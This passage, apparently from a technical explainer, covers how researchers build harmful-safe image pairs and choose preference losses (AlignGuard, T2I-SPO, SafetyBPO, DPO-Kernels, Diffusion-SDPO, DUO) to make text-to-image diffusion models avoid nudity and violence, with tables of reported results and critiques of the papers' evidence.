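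2. Add noise to it, stopping three quarters of the way to the last noising step.
3. Denoise it with the prompt "dressed", while guiding it away from "naked".

With Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, the image after the second step is

$$x_t \approx 0.24\,x_0 + 0.97\,\epsilon$$

The noise hides most of the fine detail, but the broad shapes and colours are still faintly present. The denoiser builds the new image around them, so the woman stays in the same place with the same background.

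The third step uses classifier-free guidance with a strength of 7.5. In the usual implementation, the unwanted prompt takes the place of the empty one, so the combined prediction is

$$\tilde\epsilon = 7.5\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \text{"dressed"}) - 6.5\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \text{"naked"})$$

In the stabbing image, the noise would hide the blade and the wound but leave traces of two figures standing close together in front of something blue. With a prompt such as "two men cooking", the raised arm might become an arm stirring a pot. The men's faces and the tile pattern would probably change because they are fine details.

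Too little noise leaves the unsafe content, such as a knife, in the image, while too much also changes the surroundings, such as the kitchen. The amount may not need careful tuning, though. Patel and colleagues varied it and found only marginal changes in how much nudity the trained model produced and how far its other images drifted from the original model's. They tested this only for nudity, where the harm is easy to locate in the image.

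SDEdit also takes slightly less computation than generating a second image from scratch. If a full image takes 50 denoising steps, a pair made with Park and colleagues' setting takes about 87, compared with 100 for two separate images.

It works less neatly for violence. Park and colleagues split violence into four concepts and generated 64 pairs for each:

| Unsafe prompt | Safe prompt |
|---|---|
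| a man, bleeding | a man, in comfort |
| a man, suffering | a man, enjoying |
| a man, with a gun | a man, with peace |
| horror | comfort |

"Dressed" is a precise replacement for nudity, but "with peace" leaves unclear what the man should hold instead of the gun. Training was less stable for violence than for nudity, and the defence was weaker. Park and colleagues attribute the weaker defence to violence being more abstract and complex. Vague wording in the safe prompts could also have contributed to both problems, but the researchers did not test other safe prompts.

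Training against a narrow harm takes few pairs. When Park and colleagues varied the number of nudity pairs from 1 to 1,024, results improved up to 64 pairs and then levelled off. AlignGuard trains on thousands of pairs, but these cover 723 concepts, so the comparison does not show that SDEdit pairs are more efficient. They plausibly are, because closely matched pairs contain fewer random differences to average out.

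Park and colleagues also warn that matched pairs do not protect harmless things that closely resemble harmful ones. For instance, a model that unlearns blood might draw ketchup badly. They suggest adding pairs that include such lookalikes, but leave this to future work.

### Writing a safe prompt for each image

Fixed word pairs such as "naked" and "dressed" are impractical for a dataset with hundreds of harmful concepts. For LibraAlign-HF, the high-fidelity part of their LibraAlign dataset, Ruan and colleagues instead generated each harmful image with Stable Diffusion XL and had GPT-4 write a safe prompt with otherwise similar content. They then gave the safe prompt to an image-to-image version of the same generator, with the harmful image as its starting point, and produced 8,265 pairs this way.

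Ruan and colleagues call this step inpainting, which usually means redrawing only a masked region, but they describe no mask. Image-to-image generation with Stable Diffusion XL normally works like SDEdit, by adding some noise to the starting image and then denoising it. The main difference from DUO is the prompt. For the stabbing, GPT-4 might write the prompt "two men prepare dinner in a narrow kitchen with blue tiles", and the generator would start from the unsafe picture. The starting image preserves the men's positions, and the prompt helps restore details that the noise has removed, such as the tiles.

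This should give the closest match of the three editing methods, but Ruan and colleagues do not isolate its effect. Their trained model gets better quality scores than AlignGuard, but they changed the loss as well as the pairs. They also used images from Stable Diffusion XL to train the weaker Stable Diffusion 1.5, which may have improved its quality regardless of how they made the pairs. DUO's pairs, by contrast, come from the model being trained, so they contain only the kind of images it already makes.

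### Pairs in which both images are safe

In a dataset of harmful-safe pairs, the preferred image always follows the harmful prompt less closely than the rejected one, so a model trained on these pairs may learn to ignore details of harmless prompts too. Its images may also become bland if the safe images in the dataset are less attractive than the unsafe ones.

To counter this, LibraAlign-HF includes 2,495 pairs in which both images are safe, or 23% of the total. They come from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images, and the two images in each pair differ in quality. These pairs train the model to keep producing attractive images that fit ordinary prompts.

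In every pair, Ruan and colleagues prefer the image with the higher combined score, which is a quality score minus 0.15 times a safety cost from a separate model that rates harm. Quality will usually decide the safe-safe pairs, though the safety cost can still penalize subtle risks. The same rule applies to the harmful-safe pairs, so an unsafe image could be preferred if it looks much better than its counterpart. A team that adopts this rule should count how often that happens, because each such pair trains the model to produce harmful content.

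The published counts for LibraAlign-100K don't agree. The text describes 90,000 coarse pairs and 10,760 high-fidelity pairs, or 100,760 in total, which fits the dataset's name. A table comparing it with other datasets gives a total of 90,760, which would leave 80,000 coarse pairs.

The discrepancy matters little for training the generator, because the coarse pairs, which match harmful images with each other or with randomly chosen safe images, are used only to train the safety cost model. The generator learns from the 10,760 high-fidelity pairs. AlignGuard's training set has more pairs (15,690), even though the comparison table presents LibraAlign as a much larger dataset.

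### Training on a refusal

Chatbot developers usually mark a refusal as the preferred answer to a harmful request. Liu and colleagues tried two visual equivalents of a refusal on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In one, the preferred image for every unsafe prompt was completely black. In the other, it was the unsafe image with a warning sign pasted on top.

The table compares these with AlignGuard's usual pairs. IP is for harmful test prompts, while FID and CLIPScore are for harmless captions.

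| Preferred image | IP | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untreated model) | 0.51 | 33.52 | 69.77 |
| Paired safe image | 0.07 | 32.32 | 70.96 |
| Unsafe image with a warning sign | 0.16 | 33.05 | 70.01 |
| Completely black image | 0.21 | 31.22 | 85.38 |

The black image gave the worst results of the three on every measure. It has nothing in common with the stabbing image, so training treats the men, the kitchen and even the look of a photograph as part of the harm. That would explain why the model also got worse at drawing images for harmless captions. The model didn't learn to refuse reliably either. Detectors still flagged 21% of its images, and they would be unlikely to flag a black square.

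Park and colleagues raise a similar concern about SafeGen, which trains a model to blur unsafe images. They argue that training directly on blurred images could make the model worse at generating normal ones.

The warning sign did the least damage to the model's other abilities, with the best FID of the three and a CLIPScore of 33.05, compared with 32.32 for the paired safe image. The sign is the only difference within each pair, so everything else largely cancels and those abilities hardly change. But the violence also cancels wherever the sign does not cover it, which probably explains the higher IP.

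The paired safe image's advantage over the warning sign is less certain than it appears in the table. In their supplement, Liu and colleagues report a conflicting IP of 0.16 for paired images, with an FID of 71.72 and a CLIPScore of 32.98, all close to the warning sign's figures. The harm from black images is much clearer, because their FID of 85.38 is far above the other FIDs.

A refusal suits a chatbot better than an image generator. Refusals are ordinary text, and a language model already gives them some probability before safety training. The chatbot can also explain the problem and offer an alternative. An image generator almost never draws a plain black square, so training has to change the model much more to make one likely. The user also can't tell whether the square is a refusal or a malfunction. A company that runs its own image service can refuse in text without altering the generator.

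Still, these scores don't measure one benefit of the warning sign, which is that users can see that the model has withheld something. A person who asks for a stabbing and receives a cooking scene gets no explanation.

### Checking a finished pair

Each of these methods sometimes fails, so a team should check that the rejected image shows the harm, that the preferred image doesn't, and that nothing else has changed. Park and colleagues automated the first two checks for nudity. If NudeNet found no nudity in the unsafe image, or found some in the safe one, they regenerated that image.

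This takes little effort, but NudeNet's mistakes affect the results. Some preferred images may contain nudity that NudeNet missed, which would teach the model that such images are acceptable. Park and colleagues also used NudeNet to test the trained model, so their test would miss the same kind of nudity. Running a second detector, or having a person check a sample, would show how often NudeNet misses nudity.

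Checking for other changes is harder to automate. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) developed such a check in *SafetyPairs* while building pairs to test and train safety classifiers. They took unsafe images from an existing dataset and had GPT-4o write a short instruction for removing the harm from each. An image-editing model, FLUX Kontext, then carried out each instruction four times with different random seeds.

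For each edit, a language model wrote about five yes-or-no questions about concrete things in the picture, some about what should have changed and others about what should have stayed the same. For the kitchen, these might be "Is anyone holding a knife?", where the answer should be no, and "Are the tiles blue?", where it should be yes. GPT-4o answered the questions from the edited image, and the edit was rejected if any answer was wrong. If all four edits failed, the process started again with a new instruction, up to three times in total.

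The check rejected 72% of the edits. The researchers then looked at the remaining images themselves and rejected 23% of those, leaving about one edit in five. The final dataset has 1,510 pairs and took about three days to make on four A100 GPUs, or roughly 11 GPU-minutes per pair. Current editing models probably fail less often than this one from 2025, but the failure rate shows that training on unchecked pairs is risky.

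Helbling and colleagues asked about concrete details because vision-language models are poor at judging safety directly. They gave eight models a written safety policy and asked them to classify images from the finished pairs one at a time. The best model was right 73.0% of the time and GPT-4o 63.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The most common mistake was to call both images in a pair safe.

One of the eight, LLaVA 1.5, made more mistakes on pairs whose CLIP vectors were more alike. Q16 also relies on CLIP vectors, so it may be less reliable as a check when the two images match more closely.

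Editing can also introduce a subtler difference that none of these checks would catch. With SDEdit or an editing model, only the safe image is edited, which may leave it slightly smoother or more saturated than the unsafe one. If that happens in every pair, the model will learn this difference along with safety. A team using SDEdit could reduce the problem by noising the unsafe image by the same amount and denoising it with its original prompt.

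## Choosing the preference loss

Developers can use finished pairs directly in the Diffusion-DPO loss, with the safe image as the preferred one. They have one number to set in the loss, $\beta$, and it strongly affects the result. Patel and colleagues trained SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only a few denoising steps, with the ordinary DPO loss at four values of $\beta$. They counted NudeNet's detections on six sets of prompts and measured how much the model's images differed from the original model's using LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is 0 for identical images.

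| $\beta$ | Nudity detections | LPIPS | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 876 | 0 | 0.3132 |
| 1,000 | 817 | 0.0025 | 0.3132 |
| 500 | 716 | 0.0090 | 0.3130 |
| 250 | 455 | 0.0337 | 0.3126 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.1565 | 0.3103 |

A small $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference. In the worked example, a $\beta$ of 500 and a combined shift of 0.008 in the two errors gave a loss of 0.018. With a $\beta$ of 100, the same shift gives a loss of 0.37, and the model has to shift five times as far to reach 0.018. As the table shows, lowering $\beta$ from 250 to 100 removed most of the remaining nudity, but it also made the images differ from the originals nearly five times as much.

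Developers can't copy a value of $\beta$ from one paper to another. A value of 1,000 did almost nothing here, yet Liu and colleagues used 5,000 for AlignGuard and removed most of the flagged images. How far training moves a model at a given $\beta$ also depends on the learning rate, the length of training, and whether the code sums or averages the squared error over the image. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on 16,384 numbers per image, so the sum is 16,384 times the average. In practice, developers can try several values and plot safety against image change, as Patel and colleagues did.

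The loss has two weaknesses that no choice of $\beta$ fixes. It trains the model to draw something other than what the prompt describes, and it does not account for how good either image looks. AlignGuard addresses the first problem and T2I-SPO the second.

### Preferring the safe image under both prompts

To keep the model following harmless prompts, Liu and colleagues use every pair twice, once with the harmful prompt $c_u$ and once with its safe rewrite $c_s$. If $L(x^+, x^-, c)$ is the Diffusion-DPO loss for a preferred image, a rejected image and a prompt, AlignGuard's loss is

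$$L_{\text{AlignGuard}} = L(x^+, x^-, c_u) + L(x^+, x^-, c_s)$$

Suppose the harmful prompt is "a man stabs another man in a kitchen" and the harmless one is "two men cook in a kitchen". The first term trains the model to draw the cooking scene when the user asks for the stabbing, and the second trains it to draw the same scene when the user asks for cooking. The original model made that scene from the harmless prompt, so the second term rewards the model for continuing to follow harmless prompts.

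Liu and colleagues tested the second term by leaving it out:

| Training | IP | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untreated model) | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| First term only | 0.16 | 74.82 | 30.78 |
| Both terms | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

With the first term alone, FID got worse by about 5 points and CLIPScore fell by 2.7. Adding the second term cut the damage to FID by three quarters and the damage to CLIPScore by more than half. (The accompanying text has the directions reversed. It describes a lower FID and a higher CLIPScore without the second term.)

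The second term also lowered IP from 0.16 to 0.07, which is surprising for a term meant to protect quality. This may be because it penalizes the unsafe image a second time.

Adding the term requires no new images, only extra runs of the denoiser with the second prompt. Any dataset made by rewriting prompts already contains that prompt. A team that made its safe images with SDEdit can use the editing prompt instead, if that prompt describes the whole safe image.

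The second term has a weakness, though, because the preferred image is the same for both prompts. A model could satisfy the whole loss by drawing the cooking scene for both. The model never trains on a case where it should keep something that only looks dangerous, such as a chef holding a knife. Liu and colleagues give a kitchen with knives as an example of a safe image, but nothing in the loss marks it as safe.

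### Letting image quality affect the label

AlignGuard always prefers the safe image, even if it is ugly and the unsafe image is a fine painting with a little blood in it. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed weighing the two considerations against each other. They first called the method SC-DPO and later renamed it T2I-SPO. It gives each image a composite reward:

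$$R_\lambda(x, c) = Q(x, c) - \lambda\, C(x)$$

Here $Q$ is a quality score that predicts how much people would like the image for that prompt. $C$ is the safety cost, which is higher for more harmful images and can be negative for safe ones. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much quality offsets one unit of $C$. In each pair, the image with the higher composite reward is labeled as preferred.

As an invented example, suppose the harmful image has a quality of 21.0 and a cost of +5, while its safe counterpart has a quality of 19.9 and a cost of −6. The choice of $\lambda$ then decides the label:

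| $\lambda$ | Reward of harmful image | Reward of safe image | Preferred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21.0 − 0.25 = 20.75 | 19.9 + 0.30 = 20.20 | Harmful |
| 0.10 | 21.0 − 0.50 = 20.50 | 19.9 + 0.60 = 20.50 | Tie |
| 0.15 | 21.0 − 0.75 = 20.25 | 19.9 + 0.90 = 20.80 | Safe |

The tipping point is the quality gap divided by the cost gap, here $1.1 / 11 = 0.10$. At the value Ruan and colleagues chose, 0.15, the harmful image would need a quality lead of more than 1.65 to win this pair. If the quality score behaves like PickScore, a common predictor of people's preferences, such leads should be unusual, since the average PickScores of all the methods they compared lie between about 18.4 and 19.8 on harmful prompts.

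After labelling the pairs, Ruan and colleagues train with the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss. This makes T2I-SPO easy to adopt, because it changes the data but not the training code. The composite reward affects training only through the label, so a pair in which the safe image scores 0.01 higher has the same effect as one in which it scores 5 higher. In the example, the safe image scores 0.55 higher when $\lambda$ is 0.15. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that lead means a 63% chance of being preferred, but the label records the preference as certain. Small errors in either score can also reverse the label of a close pair.

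The cost comes from a separate model, an image encoder with a small trainable layer on top. Ruan and colleagues train it to give harmful images higher costs than safe ones, and add a penalty that keeps the costs of safe images close together. Without the penalty, an arbitrary cost difference between two safe images could outweigh a real difference in quality. For example, at a $\lambda$ of 0.15, a cost gap of 2 cancels a quality gap of 0.3.

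To choose $\lambda$, they trained models at several values and plotted IP on I2P against CLIPScore on harmless captions. Smaller values gave less safe models, and larger ones reduced CLIPScore. Ruan and colleagues note that above some threshold, safety determines every label and the method becomes ordinary safety-only training. Small differences in cost, rather than quality, would then also determine the labels of pairs with two safe images, which may explain part of the decline in CLIPScore.

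This sweep is better evidence for composite labels than the comparison with AlignGuard, because it changes only the labels of the pairs. In that comparison, AlignGuard had the lower IP on the full I2P set, while T2I-SPO preserved more image quality.

### Giving slow pairs extra training

T2I-SPO also includes a mechanism for pairs on which the loss falls slowly, which Ruan and colleagues attribute to updates that pull in different directions. For each pair $i$, they store the last $m$ values of the loss and compute the average drop per step. All the intermediate values cancel, so the formula comes down to

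$$v_i = \frac{L_i^{\text{oldest}} - L_i^{\text{newest}}}{m-1}$$

If a pair's loss keeps falling at less than a fifth of the average rate for the batch, the pair counts as difficult. The mechanism then works as follows:

1. It tries several alterations on both images, including sharpening, color changes, and noise combined with small erased patches.
2. It picks the alteration that changes the pair's gradient the most.
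3. It adds the altered pair to the current batch. The original pair stays in the dataset for later steps.

The difficult pair keeps its normal weight in the loss but appears again in an altered form, so the model trains on it more without reusing identical images.

With this mechanism, the training loss fell faster and ended lower, and having more alterations to choose from lowered it further. This is weak evidence that the model is safer, because a model can lower its training loss by overfitting its training pairs, and Ruan and colleagues do not report IP with and without the mechanism.

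The mechanism may also pick the wrong pairs. Each time a pair comes up in training, it gets a random denoising step and fresh noise, so its loss varies by chance. The run had 15,000 steps with 12 pairs each, so each of the 10,760 pairs came up only about 17 times, which leaves few values for estimating a trend. Mislabeled pairs, such as one whose supposedly safe image still shows a wound, would probably lag as well, and the mechanism would then give the model extra training on wrong labels. A team could make better use of the list of slow pairs by having someone look at them.

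### Training a second model to steer away from

Both AlignGuard and T2I-SPO train one model. *SafetyBPO*, by You Wu, Beier Zhu and Chi Zhang, trains two and combines them during generation. Its code builds on a method called Diffusion-NPO (negative preference optimization), which starts from a gap in classifier-free guidance. As Tee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization Made Simple*, explain, guidance pushes an image towards one prediction and away from another, but ordinary preference training concentrates on the first. Diffusion-NPO trains a separate model for the second by swapping the labels in each pair:

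$$L_{\text{pos}} = L(x^+, x^-, c), \qquad L_{\text{neg}} = L(x^-, x^+, c)$$

The positive model learns to prefer safe images and the negative model learns to prefer unsafe ones. At each denoising step, the two predictions combine as

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{pos}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{pos}} - \epsilon_{\text{neg}})$$

This is the guidance formula from the introduction, rearranged, with the negative model replacing the model without a prompt. The formula amplifies the bracketed difference between the two models' predictions. If the predictions differ on whether a man is holding a knife, guidance pushes the image away from the knife. Guidance has little effect where the predictions are nearly the same, as they might be for the blue tiles of a kitchen.

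*SafetyBPO* further divides each direction into image-level and text-level preferences. An ablation added these terms one at a time and measured IP on I2P and on four sets of adversarial prompts, designed by people or programs to get past safety measures. The last column is the average over the four adversarial sets.

| Terms in training | IP on I2P | IP on adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (untreated model) | 0.38 | 0.58 |
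| Positive, text only | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Positive, image only | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Positive image and one negative term | 0.17 to 0.21 | 0.18 to 0.23 |
| Positive image and both negative terms | 0.11 | 0.09 |

More than half of the total reduction on I2P came after the negative terms were added. On adversarial prompts, the negative terms lowered IP from 0.34 to 0.09, a larger relative reduction than the positive image term achieved.

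The positive text term did little for safety and led to what the researchers call semantic collapse, in which images became distorted and lost their meaning. They attribute this to training the model on what to avoid without giving it an image to reconstruct instead, and they left the term out of the final method. Patel and colleagues also trained without a preferred image, but they added a term to keep the model's other output from changing, which probably prevented a similar collapse.

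The ablation gives no quality scores, and the detectors can miss distorted images, so its IP figures alone can't show that image quality held up. The researchers instead describe selected examples. With only the positive image term, they saw occasional distortions, and some unsafe details remained. Adding the negative image term removed more of the unsafe details but also some harmless structure. The negative text term gave more realistic backgrounds but left traces of unsafe content. Using both negative terms gave the cleanest images.

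It is less clear that two models are better than one good one. AlignGuard reduced IP on I2P from a similar starting point, 0.36, to the same final value, 0.11. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different settings, but it provides no evidence that ordinary harmful prompts require a second model.

A second model also creates two problems for developers who publish their weights. The *SafetyBPO* code loads the positive and negative models separately, so a user can leave out the negative one. The remaining protection would probably be close to that of the positive image term alone. Worse, the negative model has been trained towards unsafe images, so anyone who downloads it can use it to generate them. A company that runs its own service has neither problem. It needs memory for a second denoiser, but each step takes about as much computation as before, because classifier-free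 guidance already makes two predictions per step.

### Adding kernels to the loss

Kaippilly Mana and colleagues made the most elaborate change to the loss, a family of methods called DPO-Kernels, which they trained on their DETONATE dataset. A kernel $\kappa$ is a function that measures how similar two vectors are. In the notation used here, training maximizes

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x^+ \mid c)}{p_\theta(x^- \mid c)} + \gamma \log \frac{\kappa(e_c, e_{x^+})}{\kappa(e_c, e_{x^-})} - \alpha\,(D^+ - D^-)$$

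where $e_c$, $e_{x^+}$ and $e_{x^-}$ are vectors that represent the prompt and the two images. The first part favors the preferred image, as in DPO. The second is higher when the prompt's vector is closer to the preferred image than to the rejected one. In the third, $D^+$ and $D^-$ measure how far the denoiser's errors on each image have moved from the reference model's. The researchers tried three kernels and three ways of measuring this distance: KL, Rényi and Wasserstein.

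The kernel part is simpler than it looks. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gave the best results, $\kappa(u,v) = \exp(-\lVert u-v\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, and the logarithm undoes the exponential:

$$\log \frac{\kappa(e_c, e_{x^+})}{\kappa(e_c, e_{x^-})} = \frac{\lVert e_c - e_{x^-}\rVert^2 - \lVert e_c - e_{x^+}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This is a difference between two squared distances. The two images come from the dataset and don't change during training. If a frozen encoder such as CLIP produces the vectors, the expression is a constant for each pair, so its gradient is zero and it doesn't affect what the model learns. It can affect learning only if training also changes the vectors. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues also describe applying kernels to the probability part, where they would have an effect.

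The printed formula has two other worrying features. It has no sigmoid, so a pair keeps its full influence even after the model has learned it, whereas the DPO loss reduces the influence of such pairs. The last part of the formula penalizes drift on preferred images but rewards it on rejected ones, because $D^-$ has a plus sign once the bracket is multiplied out. The formula does not limit how badly the model may denoise a rejected image, including its harmless parts.

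The results on Stable Diffusion XL look impressive. (The paper abbreviates Diffusion-DPO as DDPO, a name that usually refers to a reinforcement learning method.)

| Training | Toxicity | CLIPScore | AQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untreated model) | 0.31 | 0.325 | 0.22 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.19 | 0.325 | 0.28 |
| Polynomial kernel, KL | 0.16 | 0.395 | 0.75 |
| RBF kernel, KL | 0.14 | 0.410 | 0.76 |
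| RBF kernel, Rényi | 0.12 | 0.450 | 0.80 |

All nine combinations of kernel and distance had lower toxicity than Diffusion-DPO, on both this model and Stable Diffusion 1.5. But the experiment doesn't show that the kernels caused the improvement, because the new formula differs from Diffusion-DPO in several ways, and no run sets $\gamma$ to zero or combines the Rényi distance with the ordinary loss. Replacing KL with Rényi lowered toxicity by 0.01 to 0.02 for every kernel, so some of the gain doesn't depend on the choice of kernel.

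The CLIPScores are hard to believe. Safety training normally lowers CLIPScore slightly, as it did for AlignGuard. Here CLIPScore rises 38% on hateful prompts, from 0.325 to 0.450, although the model is supposed to have learned not to draw what they describe. The paper calls its metrics normalized, but the untreated model's 0.325 is an ordinary unnormalized value, close to the 0.313 that Patel and colleagues measured for SD-Turbo.

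AQI, the Alignment Quality Index, measures how cleanly safe and unsafe samples separate inside the network. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues want training to reward this separation, so a high score partly shows that training worked as designed. It is weak evidence about the images themselves. Switching from Diffusion-DPO to the polynomial kernel with KL nearly tripled AQI, from 0.28 to 0.75, while toxicity fell only from 0.19 to 0.16.

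They also checked for overfitting with a statistic computed from the model's weights, where values below 2.5 suggest that a model will generalize well. The untreated model scored 1.82 and the RBF kernel with KL scored 2.02, but the wavelet kernel with Wasserstein distance scored 3.64, which suggests that it generalizes poorly. The case for adding kernels is weak, given this result and the possible overlap between DETONATE's training and test prompts. A convincing test would be to train models on the same pairs with and without the kernel, several times each, and have people judge the images.

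### Which loss to use

For clear harms, such as realistic gore or sexual images of real people, safety-only labels are the better choice. A composite reward can rank a harmful image above the safe version if its quality is high enough, which should never happen for these harms. AlignGuard's two-term loss is a good default here because its second term protects image quality with little downside.

Art and ambiguous scenes need more care. *SafetyBPO* reports removing the scream from an oil portrait of a screaming woman as a success, but many people would see that as damage to a harmless picture. Safety-only labels produce this result whenever the training data treat a frightening or nude subject as unsafe.

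A composite reward can avoid rejecting such pictures if the cost model scores them as mild. In another invented example, a painting of a nude has a quality of 21.0 and a cost of +1, and a clothed version has a quality of 19.5 and a cost of −6. At a $\lambda$ of 0.15, the nude has the higher reward, 20.85 to 20.40. If the cost model scores the painting as harshly as pornography, at +5, its reward drops to 20.25 and the clothed version wins. A team that uses composite labels should therefore test its cost model on art, medical images and news photographs before training on the labels.

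The two approaches can be combined. A team can always prefer the safe image when the harmful image's cost exceeds a fixed limit, and use the composite reward to rank the remaining pairs. If the composite reward favors the unsafe image, training makes the model more likely to generate it for that prompt. A developer who wants neither to encourage nor to discourage such images can drop those pairs instead. AlignGuard's second term can also be used in this scheme, as long as the safe image stays preferred under the harmless prompt, since that prompt describes the safe image.

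## Stopping preference training from damaging the model

The Diffusion-DPO loss depends only on the gap between how much the model's error has changed on the safe image and how much it has changed on the unsafe one. Training can widen this gap by reducing the error on the safe image, or by increasing the error on both images, as long as it increases more on the unsafe one.

### How the loss can fall while the safe image gets worse

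In the earlier worked example, the model's error fell by 0.004 on the safe image and rose by 0.004 on the unsafe one. Suppose that the errors instead rise by 0.002 and 0.010. With $\beta = 500$, the loss can't tell the two cases apart:

| | Error on safe image | Error on unsafe image | Difference of the two changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.104 | 0.108 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Safe image improves | 0.100 | 0.112 | −0.004 − 0.004 = −0.008 | 0.018 |
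| Both images get worse | 0.106 | 0.118 | 0.002 − 0.010 = −0.008 | 0.018 |

Preference training can easily make the model worse at drawing safe images as well as unsafe ones. The original model already predicts noise well, so its error on the safe image can fall only a little, while its error on the unsafe image can rise without limit. Because the same weights produce both images, making the model worse at drawing a stabbing in a blue-tiled kitchen can also make it worse at drawing two men cooking there.

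In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The gap between the model's errors on preferred and rejected images widened as intended, but both errors rose. In longer runs, automatic image-quality scores improved at first and then levelled off or declined, and the images developed saturated colors and texture artifacts.

Researchers who work on language models call the same failure likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports it in a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a single example, although more examples can make it worse. The paper also cites controlled experiments in which two answers that differed by only a small edit triggered the problem. If the same is true of images, the similarity between closely matched images, which protects the kitchen from being unlearned, may also make the safe image easier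 to damage.

The failure can be milder than in the example above. *ACPO* (2026) tracked the DPO reward of each answer in a vision-language model. The preferred answer's reward rose briefly and then fell to about +2, while the rejected answer's fell to −25. Because the preferred answer's reward was still positive, the model assigned that answer a higher probability than the reference model did, but almost all of the gap between the two rewards came from the rejected answer.

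### Limiting the push away from the unsafe image

Fu and colleagues' remedy, Diffusion-SDPO, weakens the push away from the rejected image whenever it would harm the preferred one. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the model's errors on the preferred and rejected images. Ordinary DPO moves the weights along $-(g^+ - g^-)$, which lowers the first error and raises the second. Diffusion-SDPO multiplies the rejected image's gradient by a factor $s$, so a training step of size $\eta$ becomes

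$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(g^+ - s\,g^-)$$

For a small step, the error on the preferred image changes by approximately

$$g^+ \cdot \Delta\theta = -\eta\left(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - s\; g^+\!\cdot g^-\right)$$

This must not be positive. If $g^+ \cdot g^-$ is zero or negative, pushing away from the rejected image doesn't hurt the preferred one, and any $s$ is safe. If it is positive, the condition becomes

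$$s \le \frac{\lVert g^+\rVert^2}{g^+\!\cdot g^-}$$

In an invented example, a model has only two weights, with $g^+ = (3, 0)$ and $g^- = (4, 2)$. Then $\lVert g^+\rVert^2 = 9$ and $g^+ \cdot g^- = 12$, so the limit is $9/12 = 0.75$.

| $s$ | Change in preferred error | Change in rejected error | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | $+3\eta$ | $+8\eta$ | $+5\eta$ |
| 0.75 (the limit) | 0 | $+3\eta$ | $+3\eta$ |
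| 0.5 | $-3\eta$ | $-2\eta$ | $+1\eta$ |

Protecting the preferred image makes the reward gap between it and the rejected image grow more slowly. *DPO-Shift* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for its own method of protecting the preferred answer in language models, and recommends only a mild correction. But the gap may not have to be smaller by the end of training. *ACPO*'s method kept the preferred reward near +10 and still ended with a slightly larger gap than DPO (about 30 versus 27).

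Computing $g^+$ and $g^-$ over all of a model's weights is expensive, so Fu and colleagues use the gradients with respect to the denoiser's output, which training computes anyway. They make up for the approximation with a safety margin $\mu$ between 0 and 1:

$$s = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\lVert g^+_{\text{out}}\rVert^2}{g^+_{\text{out}}\!\cdot g^-_{\text{out}}}$$

They also keep $s$ between 0 and 1. A training step took 184 seconds with this shortcut, compared with 183 for ordinary Diffusion-DPO and 314 with the full gradients. The shortcut and the full gradients gave almost identical quality scores.

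The guarantee holds only for small steps, and Fu and colleagues warn that it weakens where the loss is sharply curved. With the shortcut, it also requires a large enough $\mu$. It covers only the images in the current training step, so it does not directly protect images outside the dataset.

Fu and colleagues tested Diffusion-SDPO on the general image preferences in Pick-a-Pic, not on safety data. The table shows two automatic scores that predict which images people will like, where higher is better:

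| Training | SD 1.5, HPS v2 | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, HPS v2 | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | −0.05 | 0.290 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred images only | 0.284 | 0.66 | 0.288 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.274 | 0.17 | 0.293 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.283 | 0.62 | 0.294 | 1.03 |

The safeguard helped a lot on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but fine-tuning on the preferred images alone worked about as well. That makes sense because Fu and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.9 for this model, which leaves the rejected image at most a tenth of the weight the limit allows. On Stable Diffusion XL, fine-tuning on preferred images made both scores worse, while the safeguard gave small gains. On Ovis-U1, a transformer with 3.6 billion parameters, the method raised the HPS v2 score to 0.308, from 0.300 with ordinary DPO.

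With the safeguard, the error on the rejected images also fell during training, as in the last row of the two-weight example. This is harmless in Pick-a-Pic, where the rejected image is often just a slightly less attractive picture, so these tests could not reveal the problem it raises for safety training. In a safety dataset, a falling error on the rejected images would mean that the model is getting better at drawing the stabbing. A team that uses Diffusion-SDPO for safety should therefore start with a small $\mu$ and check that the error on unsafe images actually rises.

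### Anchoring the model at pure noise

DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty that protects against drift. Park and colleagues found in preliminary experiments for DUO that this penalty alone did not preserve the model's other abilities. They don't explain why, but the form of the loss suggests a reason. The penalty appears in the loss only through $\beta$ and the reference model's errors, which training computes only on the paired images. Every pair in DUO's nudity data shows people, so a change that ruins pictures of bridges does not affect the loss.

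However, the penalty limits how far each pair can move the model. This limit disappears as $\beta$ approaches zero, where Park and colleagues saw somewhat degraded images and changes to unrelated subjects.

To protect the rest of the model, DUO adds a second term:

$$L_{\text{DUO}} = L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} + \gamma\,\lVert \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_T$ is pure noise and $\gamma$ is a weight. The term penalizes the model for predicting anything different from the original model at the very start of generation. (The published formula has a minus sign in front of both terms, which would reward drift. This must be another slip.)

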